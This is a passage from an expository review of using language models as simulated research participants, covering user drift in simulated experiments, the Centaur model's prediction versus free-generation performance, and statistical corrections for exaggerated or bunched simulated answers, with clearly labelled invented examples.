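Horton, Filippas and Manning (2023) reply, in a 2026 revision of *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, that experiments on people face the same difficulty. All three have a financial interest in Expected Parrot, which makes simulation software. In one of their simulations, an employer chooses a dishwasher from applicants who ask for different wages, and a $15 minimum wage then raises the lowest requests. The minimum wage had a larger effect when the prompt mentioned a reference wage of $12. Without one, the model may have guessed the usual wage from the applicants' requests, but a human manager would probably guess too. Horton and colleagues conclude that random assignment still works, and that the open question is whether the result carries over to other settings.

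There is good evidence that people fill in missing details. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, found that describing an invented country as a democracy also changed where people thought it was. Asking participants to think about the scenario in the abstract did not help. Specifying more details balanced only those details and closely related ones. A story in which chance decided whether the country was a democracy tended to balance all the background beliefs, though it raised other problems. A simulated pricing study could similarly describe a shop that sets its prices by lottery.

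Treatment text can change a simulated participant's beliefs about the scenario, such as the usual wage or the price of a rival drink, just as it can change a real person's. But it can also change the simulated participant's own characteristics, which does not happen with people. A survey question about a democracy may change where a woman thinks the country is, but it does not change her income or her race. Random assignment in a simulation still gives the effect of the text on the model's answers, as Horton and colleagues maintain, but *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) notes that this effect need not equal the effect on people.

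### A clinic that pays its patients

*The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun and colleagues, Google DeepMind, May 2026) applies the argument to the simulated person's own traits and calls the problem user drift. Let *L* be the traits stated in the persona, *X* the person's full set of traits and *A* the arm. A real trial averages outcomes over P(X | L), the same mix of people in both arms. A model infers the unstated traits with the treatment text already in its input, so it averages over P(X | A, L), which can differ between the arms. The simulated effect is then the true effect plus a selection bias, which can be positive or negative. Lin and colleagues conclude that a simulated experiment resembles an observational study, in which people in different circumstances end up with different treatments.

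In an invented example, a clinic wants to know whether paying patients $50 would bring more of them in for a blood pressure check. The persona in both arms is a 45-year-old man invited to the check, and the payment text also offers him $50. Of the clinic's real male patients of that age, 40% have low incomes. Because such payments often go to poorer patients, the model simulates a man with a low income in 70% of runs in the payment arm and 40% in the control arm.

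| | Low-income men who attend | Other men who attend | Share with low income | Overall attendance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control arm | 30% | 60% | 40% | 48% |
| Payment arm, same mix of men | 50% | 65% | 40% | 59% |
| Payment arm, as simulated | 50% | 65% | 70% | 54.5% |

The payment raises attendance by 11 points, but the simulation shows a rise of 6.5. The model predicts exactly how each kind of man responds. The 4.5-point gap comes entirely from the poorer men in the simulated payment arm, who attend less often whatever the clinic offers. Simulating more patients would not reduce the error, because it is a bias.

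### Asking both arms the same background questions

The payment cannot change a man's income last year, so his answer to a question about it should not depend on the arm. Epidemiologists call an outcome that the treatment cannot affect a negative control, and Lin and colleagues use such outcomes to detect drift. In the clinic example, the check would work like this:

1. The researcher picks facts that the persona leaves out, that were settled before the treatment and that probably affect attendance.
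2. The model receives the persona and the text for one arm, then answers a single background question. Each question gets a separate run, without the question about attendance, so that one answer cannot influence another.
3. The researcher repeats this many times for every persona in both arms and compares the answers.

| Invented answers | Control arm | Payment arm |
|---|---|---|
| Income below $30,000 last year | 40% | 70% |
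| No health insurance last year | 10% | 25% |
| A parent with high blood pressure | 45% | 46% |

Lin and colleagues measure the gap with the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in the share choosing each option. For income, the two differences are 30 points each, so the distance is 30 points. They calculate the distance for each persona and then average, so that opposite shifts in two personas do not cancel out.

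Some gap will appear by chance. With 30 runs per arm and a yes-or-no question that splits evenly, the expected gap is about 10 points even if nothing has shifted. With five runs per arm, it is about 25 points. Averaging over personas does not remove this, because the gaps are absolute differences and cannot cancel out. Comparing two batches of runs from the control arm shows how large a gap chance alone produces.

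Choosing the questions is hard. In one of Lin and colleagues' tests, simulated users discussed a book with a recommendation program and then said whether they had heard of it before. A real conversation could change that answer. Questions about race and citizenship are safer, but the answers may reveal little about the traits that matter for the outcome. The check also shows only which income the model gives when asked, and the model may not rely on any income when it answers the attendance question.

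### Results of the tests and the correction

Lin and colleagues ran the check on six models, including Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Gemma 4 31B and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B. Each persona consisted only of an age and a sex. In a survey experiment, simulated people read a statement for or against making border security a priority, then rated the priority of reducing illegal immigration. In two other experiments, a program recommended a book or a film in favourable or unfavourable terms, and the simulated user said how likely they were to read or watch it. The researchers used 100 personas and 30 runs per arm for most models, and 10 personas and five runs for Gemini.

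Answers to the background questions differed between arms in all three experiments, by amounts that varied widely between models. GPT-OSS-20B and the small Gemma 3 4B showed very little drift in the film experiment. They were also the worst at recalling their persona after a conversation, so Lin and colleagues suspect that drift comes with the ability to infer a coherent person from the context. If so, better models may drift more, but six models are too few to tell.

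To correct for this, the researcher first asks the simulated people in both arms for further traits. For each persona, the researcher picks one of the answers at random, adds it to the persona in both arms and runs the experiment again. The researcher repeats this until the gap between the two arms' background answers is small enough.

In the survey experiment the gap eventually shrank, but for several models it first grew as the researchers added region, income, education and marital status. Adding religion tended to reduce it, and adding questions tied to the topic, such as whether the person's industry often employs immigrants, reduced it further. Results for books and films were mixed, with clear improvement for Gemma 4 31B and little change for GPT-OSS-20B. The estimated treatment effects changed during the early rounds and then levelled off, which suggests that drift had distorted them.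 Lin and colleagues did not compare the final estimates with effects on real people, so the tests do not show whether the estimates became more accurate.

The correction makes the arms alike but not representative. In the clinic example, drawing incomes equally from both arms gives 55% of the men in each arm a low income. Attendance would then be 43.5% in the control arm and 56.75% in the payment arm, an effect of about 13 percentage points instead of 11. The clinic would do better to assign incomes from its own records or a census, so that 40% of the men in each arm have low incomes.

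### Why many simulated effects still match

GPT-4's predictions correlated strongly with real effects across 70 survey experiments. This is evidence that drift in the simulated person does not usually overwhelm the effects of short messages on attitudes, though drift may still occur. Nakajima (2026), in *Passing Coarse Marginal Checks Can Be Cheap*, notes that a particular panel of simulated people can be faulty even when forecasts across many studies are good, and that a simulated person can change while the persona text stays the same. Drift may also have contributed to GPT-4's exaggeration of the effects, but nobody has measured how much.

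A simulated effect can match the real one exactly because two errors cancel out. Suppose that the model in the clinic example still simulates too many low-income men in the payment arm but also exaggerates their response, so that 56% of them attend instead of 50%, while 66% of the others attend. Overall attendance in that arm is then 59%, and the simulated effect is 11 points, the same as the real one. A clinic that used this simulation to decide which patients to pay would estimate the effect on low-income men at 26 points instead of 20.

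Lin and colleagues' argument implies that drift should be worst for treatments that, in ordinary life, go to particular kinds of people, such as discounts, payments and referrals. Two wordings of a flu reminder are much less likely to make the model simulate different patients. A model's accuracy in simulating message experiments is therefore weak evidence that it can simulate a payment. Testing it against earlier payment trials with known results would give better evidence, ideally using trials that report the effect separately for richer and poorer patients.

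## Predicting a series of decisions

Many outcomes in health and social research are series of decisions. A patient decides every morning whether to take a pill, and an adult decides every autumn whether to get a flu vaccine, knowing how earlier decisions turned out. A model can predict such a series in two ways. In one-step prediction, it reads a real person's choices so far and predicts the next one. The researcher then adds the person's real choice to the prompt, whether or not the prediction was right, and asks the model to predict the following choice. In free generation, also called open-loop simulation, the model reads only the instructions and produces the whole series, building on its own earlier choices.

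A clinic with years of patient records can use one-step prediction. A researcher piloting a new experiment has no human choices to put in the prompt, so they have to use free generation.

### Why good next-choice predictions can mislead

Psychologists often study learning with imaginary slot machines, which they call bandits. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) uses a task with two machines. Machine 1 pays out 80% of the time and machine 2 pays out 20%, until the odds swap halfway through without warning. People usually take several rounds to notice and change machines.

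In an invented example, a woman plays 20 rounds and the odds swap after round 10.

| | Rounds 1–10 | Rounds 11–20 |
|---|---|---|
| Machine that usually pays | 1 | 2 |
| Her choices | 1 2 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 | 1 1 1 2 2 2 2 2 2 2 |

A rule that always predicts a repeat of her last choice is right in 16 of the 19 rounds after the first, or 84%. One of its three misses is round 14, when she finally responds to the swap. The rule looks like a good model of her even though it ignores payoffs.

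The problem shows up in free generation, where the rule continues from its own choices. Suppose it picks its first machine at random and then repeats its last choice 84% of the time. It switches machines about once every six rounds, regardless of which machine is better. In every round, before and after the swap, about half of the simulated participants choose machine 1. Among real participants, that share might fall from 85% before the swap to 20% after it.

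Flu vaccination is probably similar. If most adults do what they did last winter, a model can predict their choices well by copying last winter's. But copying would not help it estimate how many people a new reminder would persuade to start.

### Centaur and its training data

The best-known model of this kind is Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues introduced in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (*Nature*, 2025). They first assembled Psych-101, a collection of transcripts from 160 psychology experiments in which 60,092 participants made 10,681,650 choices. Each transcript covers one participant's whole session in plain text, including the instructions, what the participant saw, every choice and any feedback. For example, a line from a slot-machine experiment records that the participant pressed C and lost 8 points.

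The researchers then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta with 70 billion parameters (numbers learned in training). They kept those parameters fixed and trained only small added components, called adapters, equal to 0.15% of the model's size. The training aimed only to raise the probability that the model assigned to each recorded human choice, and took about five days on one graphics processor. Each choice in a transcript follows the person's real earlier choices, so Centaur was trained throughout to predict one step ahead.

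Binz and colleagues scored the predictions with the negative log-likelihood (NLL). If *p₁* is the probability the model gave to the choice the person actually made in round 1, and so on for all *T* rounds, then

NLL = −[ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_T] / T

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.5 to the three choices a person actually made. The negative logarithms are 0.22, 0.11 and 0.69, and their average is 0.34. Lower is better, and giving each of two options a probability of 0.5 scores 0.69. The measure penalizes overconfidence, because a model that gives the actual choice a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6 to the sum before averaging.

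For the main test, the researchers trained Centaur on 90% of the participants in each experiment and used it to predict the choices of the rest. They compared Centaur with the original Llama and with cognitive models, which are formulas psychologists write for one kind of task. They also tested Centaur on three experiments that differed from the training data: a familiar task with a new story, a slot-machine task with three machines, and a set of logic problems.

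| Average NLL (lower is better) | Centaur | Llama 3.1 70B | Cognitive models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task, new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Three slot machines | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logic problems | 1.65 | 1.92 | – |

Centaur beat the cognitive models in all but one of the familiar experiments. Its score of 0.44 means it typically gave a person's actual choice a probability of about 64%, compared with about 57% for the cognitive models.

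The comparison gave Centaur some advantages. Each cognitive model used one set of parameters for everyone, while Centaur could adapt to each person by reading their earlier choices. Namazova and colleagues note that researchers normally fit cognitive models to each participant separately. In the task with three slot machines, the cognitive model used parameters from a different experiment, and its score of 0.98 was little better than the 1.10 for random guessing.

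Centaur's advantage over cognitive models can depend on seeing the earlier choices. When Binz and colleagues had it predict each choice in two experiments without the previous ones, it only matched the cognitive models.

### The case for Centaur as a simulated participant

Binz and colleagues suggest using Centaur to prototype experiments, for example to find which design produces the largest effect, how few participants would be enough, or how likely a study is to detect an effect. All of these uses need free generation, so the results in the table above support them only indirectly.

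Direct support comes from three experiments in which the researchers fed Centaur's own choices back into it. In the horizon task, which measures how the number of choices left affects people's exploration of two slot machines, simulated participants earned an average of 54.1 points and people earned 52.8. The simulated participants also explored uncertain options about as much as people did. In the two-step task, some people plan ahead and others repeat choices that were rewarded. The simulated participants included both types and mixtures of the two.

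In the third experiment, participants predicted another player's moves in economic games. Centaur was right 64% of the time when the other player was human and 35% of the time when it was an artificial agent, which people had also found harder to predict. In the *Nature* paper, the 64% applies only to this game, though press coverage has since quoted it as Centaur's accuracy across experiments.

### Removing or falsifying the task

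Xie and Zhu (2025) suspected that Centaur relied on patterns in the sequence of choices. In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, they separated the choice history from the task information. Centaur still beat the cognitive models when the prompt did not describe the task. In other tasks, it did worse than those models when the choice history was missing.

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, went further, using the four tasks that Centaur had predicted best. They tested three altered prompts:

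- They deleted the instructions but kept the description of what happened in each round.
- They deleted everything except the participant's choices.
- They replaced the instructions with an order to answer J every time, whatever else the text contained.

Centaur still beat the cognitive models on all four tasks when the instructions were missing or false, and on two of them when it was given only the choices. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur does not truly understand instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues. However, it did significantly better with the original prompts, so it was using some of the missing information.

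The order to answer J is weaker evidence than it looks, because Centaur was trained to predict what a person did next, and the transcripts after the false instruction showed people pressing other keys. A good predictor would predict that these people would keep disregarding the order. The choices-only test is harder to explain away, because nothing in its prompt could reveal the task. It shows that on some tasks a person's habits alone can predict their choices better than a published theory of the task, which is also a criticism of the theories. Chris Burr, a researcher at the Alan Turing Institute, said in the Live Science article *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* that the Centaur programme was "not refuted" but that the burden of proof had shifted.

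Oh and Gobet ran a broader test in August 2026 with eight smaller models that they had trained on Psych-101. They used 27 experiments and removed information in stages. Their measure, information retention, compares the score on an altered prompt with the score on the full one:

R = (chance − NLL of altered prompt) / (chance − NLL of full prompt)

Chance is the score for random guessing. With two options it is 0.69, so if the NLL rises from 0.44 to 0.48, *R* is (0.69 − 0.48) / (0.69 − 0.44), or 0.84. A value of 1 means nothing is lost, 0 means the predictions are no better than guessing, and a negative value means they are worse.

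| What the prompt contained | Information retained |
|---|---|
| Everything | 1.00 |
| No instructions | 0.84 |
| General words, such as "some points", in place of stimuli and feedback | −0.12 |
| Choices and a minimal instruction | −0.26 |

As in Liu and Ding's test, deleting the instructions made the models' predictions only slightly worse. But hiding what participants saw and won eliminated the models' advantage over guessing, so choice history alone was not enough in most experiments. Some of that loss may come from the strangeness of the altered text, since a model that only lacked information could still do as well as guessing.

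Oh and Gobet also shuffled the order of earlier rounds. The predictions barely changed in a task where people pick the odd one out of three objects, where the order carries no information. They did change, as they should, in a task where each offer depends on the person's previous answer. Together, these tests make it unlikely that the models rely only on copying habits, at least for one-step prediction in familiar experiments.

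### Letting Centaur play by itself

None of those tests involved free generation. Namazova and colleagues compared both kinds of performance on three tasks, and the reversal task described above gave the clearest contrast. Their human-like benchmark there was not a group of people but a standard learning formula, the Rescorla–Wagner model, which generated the choices that the other models had to predict. It keeps an estimated value for each machine and updates the estimate for the machine it has just played:

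new value = old value + α × (payoff − old value)

The researchers set the learning rate α and both starting values to 0.5. After a win on machine 1, which pays 1, that machine's value rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.75. A second formula turns the two values into probabilities of choosing each machine. It includes a setting, here 2.5, for how strongly the difference between the values affects the choice. The model now chooses machine 1 about 65% of the time.

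Centaur predicted these choices better than Llama 3.1 70B did. But when each model generated its own 100 rounds, Llama's behaviour was closer to the expected reversal. Centaur's reversal was weak and varied greatly between runs. In some of its 32 runs it settled on machine 1 and kept choosing it to the end, even after the machine stopped paying well, and in others it switched between the machines seemingly at random.

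In the horizon task, participants make four instructed choices and then either one or six free choices. People explore more when they have six free choices, because they can use what they learn in later choices. Centaur predicted people's choices about as well as the specialised cognitive model did. When it generated its own choices, however, it did not explore more with six choices left, and it did not improve over those choices as people did.

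This seems to contradict the horizon-task result in the *Nature* paper, but the two teams compared different things. Binz and colleagues looked at total points and a measure of exploration, while Namazova and colleagues looked at how often the best option was chosen in each round. A simulation can match people's average score without reproducing how they reach it. It is unclear from the published results whether the different measures explain the whole disagreement.

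Centaur was not trained on the last of the three tasks, the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test. Participants sort cards by an unstated rule, such as colour or shape, and must adapt when the rule changes. Centaur made many more errors than people did, both by sticking to the old rule and by losing track of the current one. The specialised cognitive model did better than Centaur at both prediction and generation.

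Other critics object to Centaur as a theory of the mind. *Centaur: A model without a theory* (2025) argues that a model can predict behaviour well without explaining it, and *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls Centaur a model of behaviour without cognition. These objections matter less for simulated participants. Namazova and colleagues point out that AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, is useful without reproducing how proteins fold.

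O'Grady (2025) reports in *Science* that critics found Centaur could recall far more digits than a person can and respond with superhuman reaction times. One reason it recalls so much is that its prompt contains the entire session (*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, 2026), so it can look up earlier rounds that a person would have to remember. A researcher piloting a memory test on Centaur could therefore badly misjudge how hard the test is for people.

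### The authors' later evidence

The researchers who built Centaur had not answered Live Science's questions about Liu and Ding's study when it published its article. Namazova and colleagues thank Binz for feedback on using and evaluating Centaur but do not report Binz's view of their results.

*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) introduces Psych-201, a dataset of 25.9 million responses from about 208,000 participants. On experiments absent from Centaur's training, fine-tuning improved predictions by an average of 0.28 standard deviations (standard error 0.10). This is evidence against the idea that Centaur merely memorised patterns in its training experiments. But the paper again measured one-step prediction, so the result doesn't answer the criticism of Centaur's free generation.

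The same paper compared base models, which are trained only to predict text, with their assistant, reasoning and image-processing versions. The base models predicted human choices better in almost every comparison, which is a caution for researchers who use ordinary chat models. The average gaps were small, between 0.07 and 0.14 standard deviations. But for versions trained to follow instructions, the gap grew across generations of Alibaba's Qwen models, from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5.

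Assistants' most probable answers matched people's choices less often than base models' did, so answering too consistently cannot fully explain the gap between them. The gap was largest in language and reasoning tasks. People often reason with rough shortcuts, and Binz and colleagues suspect that training for correct answers overwrites what base models had learned about these shortcuts.

Adding a persona to the transcripts, with facts such as age, nationality, education and clinical diagnoses, did not help. The effect on predictions ranged from −0.02 to 0.02 standard deviations. The benefit was negligible even in experiments on child development, where age makes a known difference. This may be partly because a person's earlier choices already reveal most of what such facts could add.

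### Smaller models

Oh and Gobet showed that one-step prediction in familiar experiments does not need a model of Centaur's size. Fine-tuning their 0.6-billion-parameter model on Psych-101 cut its NLL from 0.731 to 0.528. A fine-tuned model 23 times larger had an NLL only 0.019 lower.

Matching Centaur required a model of about 3 billion parameters with adapters like Centaur's, but 0.6 billion parameters were enough with adapters four times as large. Each doubling of the human training data improved the largest model's score by a smaller amount, from 0.016 for the first doubling to 0.008 for the last.

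This plateau suggests that the models have captured most of what this kind of training can extract from these experiments. Oh and Gobet therefore recommend small models for estimating how predictable people are in a given task. If a psychologist's theory has a prediction error of 0.60 and a small fine-tuned model has an error of 0.45, the theory is missing some regularity in the choices. If both have an error of 0.45, the remaining error may be mostly chance.

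This use needs real human transcripts and does not extend to simulating a new experiment. Eight models whose scores on familiar experiments were nearly identical had NLLs between 0.79 and 1.03 on unfamiliar ones. Oh and Gobet measured only one-step predictions, so we don't yet know whether the behaviour small models generate is more or less human-like than Centaur's.

### How models without fine-tuning learn

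Researchers can also give a learning task to an ordinary chat model, whose average behaviour may resemble people's even when its learning does not. In *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, Horowitz and Plonsky (2025) had 110 people and two 2024 models, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, choose between two options 100 times. After each choice, they were shown what both options had paid.

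In one task, the safe option always paid 0. The risky one paid 1 point 90% of the time and lost 10 points 10% of the time, an average loss of 0.1 points. People chose the risky option 71% of the time, as if the rare loss hardly counted, and so did the models. To see how the choices arose, the researchers calculated how often they matched a recency rule, which picks whichever option paid more in the last round.

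| | Chose the risky option | Matched the recency rule (average of four tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 71% | 67% |
| GPT-4o mini, chat | 82% | 78% |
| GPT-4o mini, history repeated in each prompt | 90% | 82% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, chat | 85% | 91% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, history repeated in each prompt | 74% | 84% |

After a rare loss, the models avoided the risky option for one round and then mostly went back to it. People were least cautious three rounds after the loss and then gradually became more cautious, as if they expected another loss. A surprise also made people more likely to switch, even to the option that had just done badly. When they had played safe and saw the risky option lose 10 points, 58% chose it in the next round, compared with 48% after it had won. A simulation that matched only the 71% would miss these patterns.

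Stronger models also differ from people by playing too well. In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared 360 people with five models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. In the Iowa Gambling Task, players draw cards from four decks, two of which pay well at first but lose money in the long run. All five models beat the human participants, and four came close to the best available strategies.

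Li and colleagues then fitted a learning formula to each player's choices. The models had higher learning rates than people and higher choice consistency, meaning they more reliably picked the deck they had found to be best. In the last ten rounds, people drew about equally from the two good decks, while each model favoured one of them.

In a betting task, players guessed whether a coin was under a red or a blue box and chose how much to stake. People bet about a quarter of their points when the boxes were split 6 to 4 and much more when the split was 9 to 1. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini bet around 90% whatever the odds.

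The two studies used different tasks and models, so they do not show that stronger models have stopped overreacting to the last round. Either distortion would mislead a researcher testing a programme that people learn to use over time. Simulated users of a health app, for example, might find its most useful feature within days and never stop using it.

Newer models also have trouble with long records of real behaviour. *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (2026) tested models on records that span several settings, including online shopping. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest overall score, 44.55, compared with 39.07 for GPT-5.2. People who made the same predictions from the same information did substantially better.

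### Testing a sequence model before relying on it

If a model scores well at predicting one decision at a time, researchers can reasonably use it to predict the next choice of people whose records they hold. Using it to generate whole series of decisions requires further tests against human data that the model has not seen.

1. The researcher scores some simple alternatives on the same data, including a rule that repeats the last choice, a cognitive model fitted to each person and the language model before fine-tuning. If the repetition rule does nearly as well, the score is no evidence of learning.
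2. The researcher runs the model freely. The prompt starts with the instructions, and after each round the researcher adds the model's own choice and the payoff it would have received. Namazova and colleagues sampled from the model's probabilities at a temperature of 1, so that simulated participants could differ.
3. The researcher compares the pattern that the experiment is meant to measure, such as how many rounds people take to change machines. This means looking at single runs as well as averages. If half the simulated participants always choose machine 1 and half always choose machine 2, the average looks like indecision, although no simulated participant ever hesitated.
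4. The researcher changes something that should matter, for example by swapping the odds earlier or making both machines pay equally. The model's choices should change as people's do, which requires human data for at least one altered version.
5. The researcher repeats the free run on an experiment outside the training data that resembles the planned one. Centaur's errors on the card-sorting task would have come to light at this step.

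A health authority could apply the same tests to its vaccination records. Suppose that each winter 5% of adults start getting the flu vaccine, 5% stop and the other 90% do what they did the year before. Predicting that everyone will repeat last winter's choice would then be right 90% of the time. To test a model, the authority would give it only the first winter's records, have it simulate the next four winters, and compare how many people start and stop each year with the actual records. The best records for this would include a winter when the authority introduced something new, such as a reminder, because a model that only continues people's habits would miss any rise in vaccination that followed.

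## Calibration and overconfidence

A simulation can be overconfident in three ways. It can predict treatment effects that are too large, produce answers that vary too little, or assign a probability too close to 0 or 1 to one person's response. Each failure needs its own test, and correcting one does not correct the others. All of these corrections need some human data, because a model's output alone does not show how far it is from what people do.

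### Shrinking predicted effects

A researcher corrects exaggerated effects by simulating past experiments with known results and comparing the simulated effects with the real ones. Suppose a health authority has tested five flu reminders on real people and now simulates all five trials with the same model and prompt. The numbers are invented and show the rise in vaccination in percentage points.

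| Reminder | Predicted effect | Observed effect | Corrected prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 6 | 2 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 8 | 5 | 3.8 |
| 5 | 10 | 4 | 4.6 |

The authority fits a straight line that predicts the observed effect from the simulated one:

corrected effect = 0.6 + 0.4 × predicted effect

The slope of 0.4 means that for each additional point the model predicts, the observed effect is only 0.4 points larger on average. A slope below 1 means that the differences between predictions are too large. If the model predicts 8 points for a sixth reminder, the corrected forecast is 0.6 + 0.4 × 8, or 3.8 points. A trial sized to detect an 8-point rise would usually miss one of 3.8 points.

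The slope equals the correlation between predicted and observed effects multiplied by the standard deviation of the observed effects divided by that of the predicted ones. Here the correlation is 0.8 and the observed effects vary half as much as the predicted ones, so the slope is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Even if the predicted effects varied only as much as the observed ones, they would need some shrinking, because part of their variation is error.

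In the example, the correction cuts the average miss from 3 points to 0.8. That figure is optimistic because the line was fitted to the same five reminders. If the authority predicts each reminder from the other four, the average miss is 1.3 points, still less than half the original.

Five experiments are too few to estimate the slope precisely. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.15 to 0.95, so the data are compatible with a model that hardly exaggerates effects and with one that has no predictive value. The forecast for the sixth reminder is also uncertain, with a 95% range from about 0 to 8 points. That range is based on how far past predictions missed. A simulation's own confidence interval leaves out these errors, which helps explain why so few of GPT-4's intervals contained the original effect in the experiments that Cui, Li and Zhou reran.

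Ashokkumar and colleagues used GPT-4 to simulate effects that were about twice the real ones, which would mean a slope of roughly 0.5. Vivalt found slopes of 0.86 to 0.90 for 2026 models that forecast effects directly. Applying GPT-4's correction to one of these forecasts would turn an accurate 4-point prediction into 2 points. The slope is therefore specific to the model, the prompt and the kind of experiment. It may also be lower within a single megastudy than across a mixed archive, because GPT-4's correlations were lower within megastudies.

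Shrinking every prediction with the same line does not change the order of the reminders, so if a model ranks them wrongly, the correction will not fix the ranking.

### Answers that vary too little

Researchers noticed early that simulated answers bunch together. Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, asked ChatGPT to adopt different personas and rate 11 social and political groups on a feeling thermometer, a scale for how warmly people feel towards a group. The average ratings were close to those in the American National Election Studies, but individual ratings varied less than real people's. Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2024), in *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model*, reported similarly low variation in GPT-3.5's answers.

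One possible cause is that language models are bad at drawing random answers. In *Do LLMs Play Dice?*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) gave models such as GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 problems that follow a standard probability distribution, such as exam scores around a known average. The models could often name the right distribution, but the 100 values they produced usually did not fit it. They did better when they wrote a short program to draw the values. The program helped much less when the distribution had no known formula, as is usual for human behaviour.

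To detect bunching, researchers compare simulated and human answers on their standard deviation and on the share of respondents who chose the most popular answer. They have to do this separately for each group, because a simulated sample can vary too little within groups and too much between them.

The Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, found both problems in a test published in September 2026. Smith and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, compared digital twins' answers with the results of high-quality opinion polls. The twins estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. According to *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, a chapter of the same report, the simulated respondents also tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and made some answers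 look nearly universal.

A poll could hide both faults. Suppose there are equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, and a survey asks whether hospitals should require staff to get a flu vaccine.

| Support for the requirement | Democrats | Republicans | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real respondents | 70% | 40% | 55% |
| Simulated respondents | 97% | 13% | 55% |

The overall figure is exactly right, but the simulated parties are 84 points apart instead of 30, and almost no simulated participant disagrees with their own party. A hospital relying on the simulation would conclude that it could not persuade Republican staff, when 40% already agree.

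The slope correction also works here if the researcher has human answers to similar questions. Multiplying each group's distance from the overall figure by 30/84 brings the Democrats back to 70% and the Republicans to 40%. But models can also understate the gaps between groups. Morris, Leff and Enns report in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* that when the survey company Verasight tested several common industry methods in 2026, the simulated party groups were pulled towards an even split. Correcting that error means widening the gaps, so a researcher who narrowed them, assuming that models always stereotype, would have made it worse.

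Verasight also found that raising the number of simulated respondents from 500 to 5,000 cut the average error only from 6.8 to 6.7 percentage points. Nearly all of the error was therefore bias, which a larger sample does not reduce. One simulated panel, THESEUS, came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of President Trump, which pollsters ask about constantly, but missed by as much as 12.8 points on newer or less prominent topics. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has an interest in the outcome, but its findings agree with Pew's on the main point.

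Kennedy, Shor and Austin (2026) found that accuracy fell sharply for people with less common combinations of traits, such as Black Republicans. Pollsters would often most like to simulate these people, because so few of them answer surveys. They also found that changing only the order of the facts in a persona could move the overall result by ten percentage points or more. A correction fitted to one prompt may therefore fail if the prompt changes.

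### Widening the answers statistically

A researcher who knows how much human answers vary can stretch the simulated ones to match, as Abels and colleagues did for national value surveys. Each answer moves away from the average by a constant factor:

new answer = average + (human standard deviation / simulated standard deviation) × (old answer − average)

Suppose people rate how likely they are to get vaccinated from 0 to 100, and the standard deviation is 30 for their ratings and 10 for simulated ones. The scaling factor is 30 / 10 = 3. If the control arm averages 52, a simulated rating of 60 becomes 52 + 3 × (60 − 52) = 76.

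A researcher who stretches simulated answers to widen their spread has to stretch each arm of an experiment around its own average. If the control arm averages 52 and the message arm 60, tripling every answer's distance from the joint average of 56 would move the two averages to 44 and 68. The correction alone would triple the treatment effect from 8 points to 24.

Stretching also pushes some ratings off the scale. A simulated 70 in the control arm becomes 106, and cutting such ratings back to 100 shifts the average. Nor does stretching add information about individuals, because it makes the enthusiastic simulated people more enthusiastic whether or not the model had picked the right ones. It does make significance tests more realistic.

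### Asking for words instead of a number

Some of the bunching comes from how researchers ask the question. Maier, Rismal and colleagues (2025), working at the consultancy PyMC Labs and at Colgate-Palmolive, tested this in *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings*. They used 57 surveys on ideas for personal care products, with 9,300 answers in total. In each survey, 150 to 400 American participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to buy the product. The researchers gave GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash personas with facts such as age and income, showed them the same picture of the product idea and asked the same question.

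When the models had to reply with a single number, they usually chose 3 and almost never 1 or 5. Most real participants chose 4 or 5. Urging the models to use the top of the scale made the distribution slightly more realistic but the product ranking worse.

The researchers' alternative, semantic-similarity rating, has four steps:

1. The model writes a sentence or two about whether it would buy the product.
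2. A second program converts this text into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. Texts with similar meanings have similar lists.
3. The researcher has written a reference statement for each point on the scale, from one that clearly rejects the product to one that clearly wants it. The program measures how similar the model's text is to each of the five.
4. The similarities become probabilities. A mildly positive reply might count as 5% of a 1, 10% of a 2, 20% of a 3, 40% of a 4 and 25% of a 5.

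The reply is therefore converted into a spread of possible ratings, which preserves hesitation that a single number would hide. Maier and colleagues repeated the last two steps with six different sets of reference statements and averaged the results.

They judged the result in two ways. One was the similarity between the simulated and human distributions, which is 1 minus the largest gap between their cumulative distributions. For example, if 25% of people but 90% of simulated consumers answer 3 or lower, and that is the largest gap on the scale, the similarity is 1 − 0.65 = 0.35. The other was the ranking of the 57 products by average rating.

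| Method, with GPT-4o | Correlation, as a share of the human maximum | Similarity of distributions |
|---|---|---|
| The model gives a number | 80% | 0.26 |
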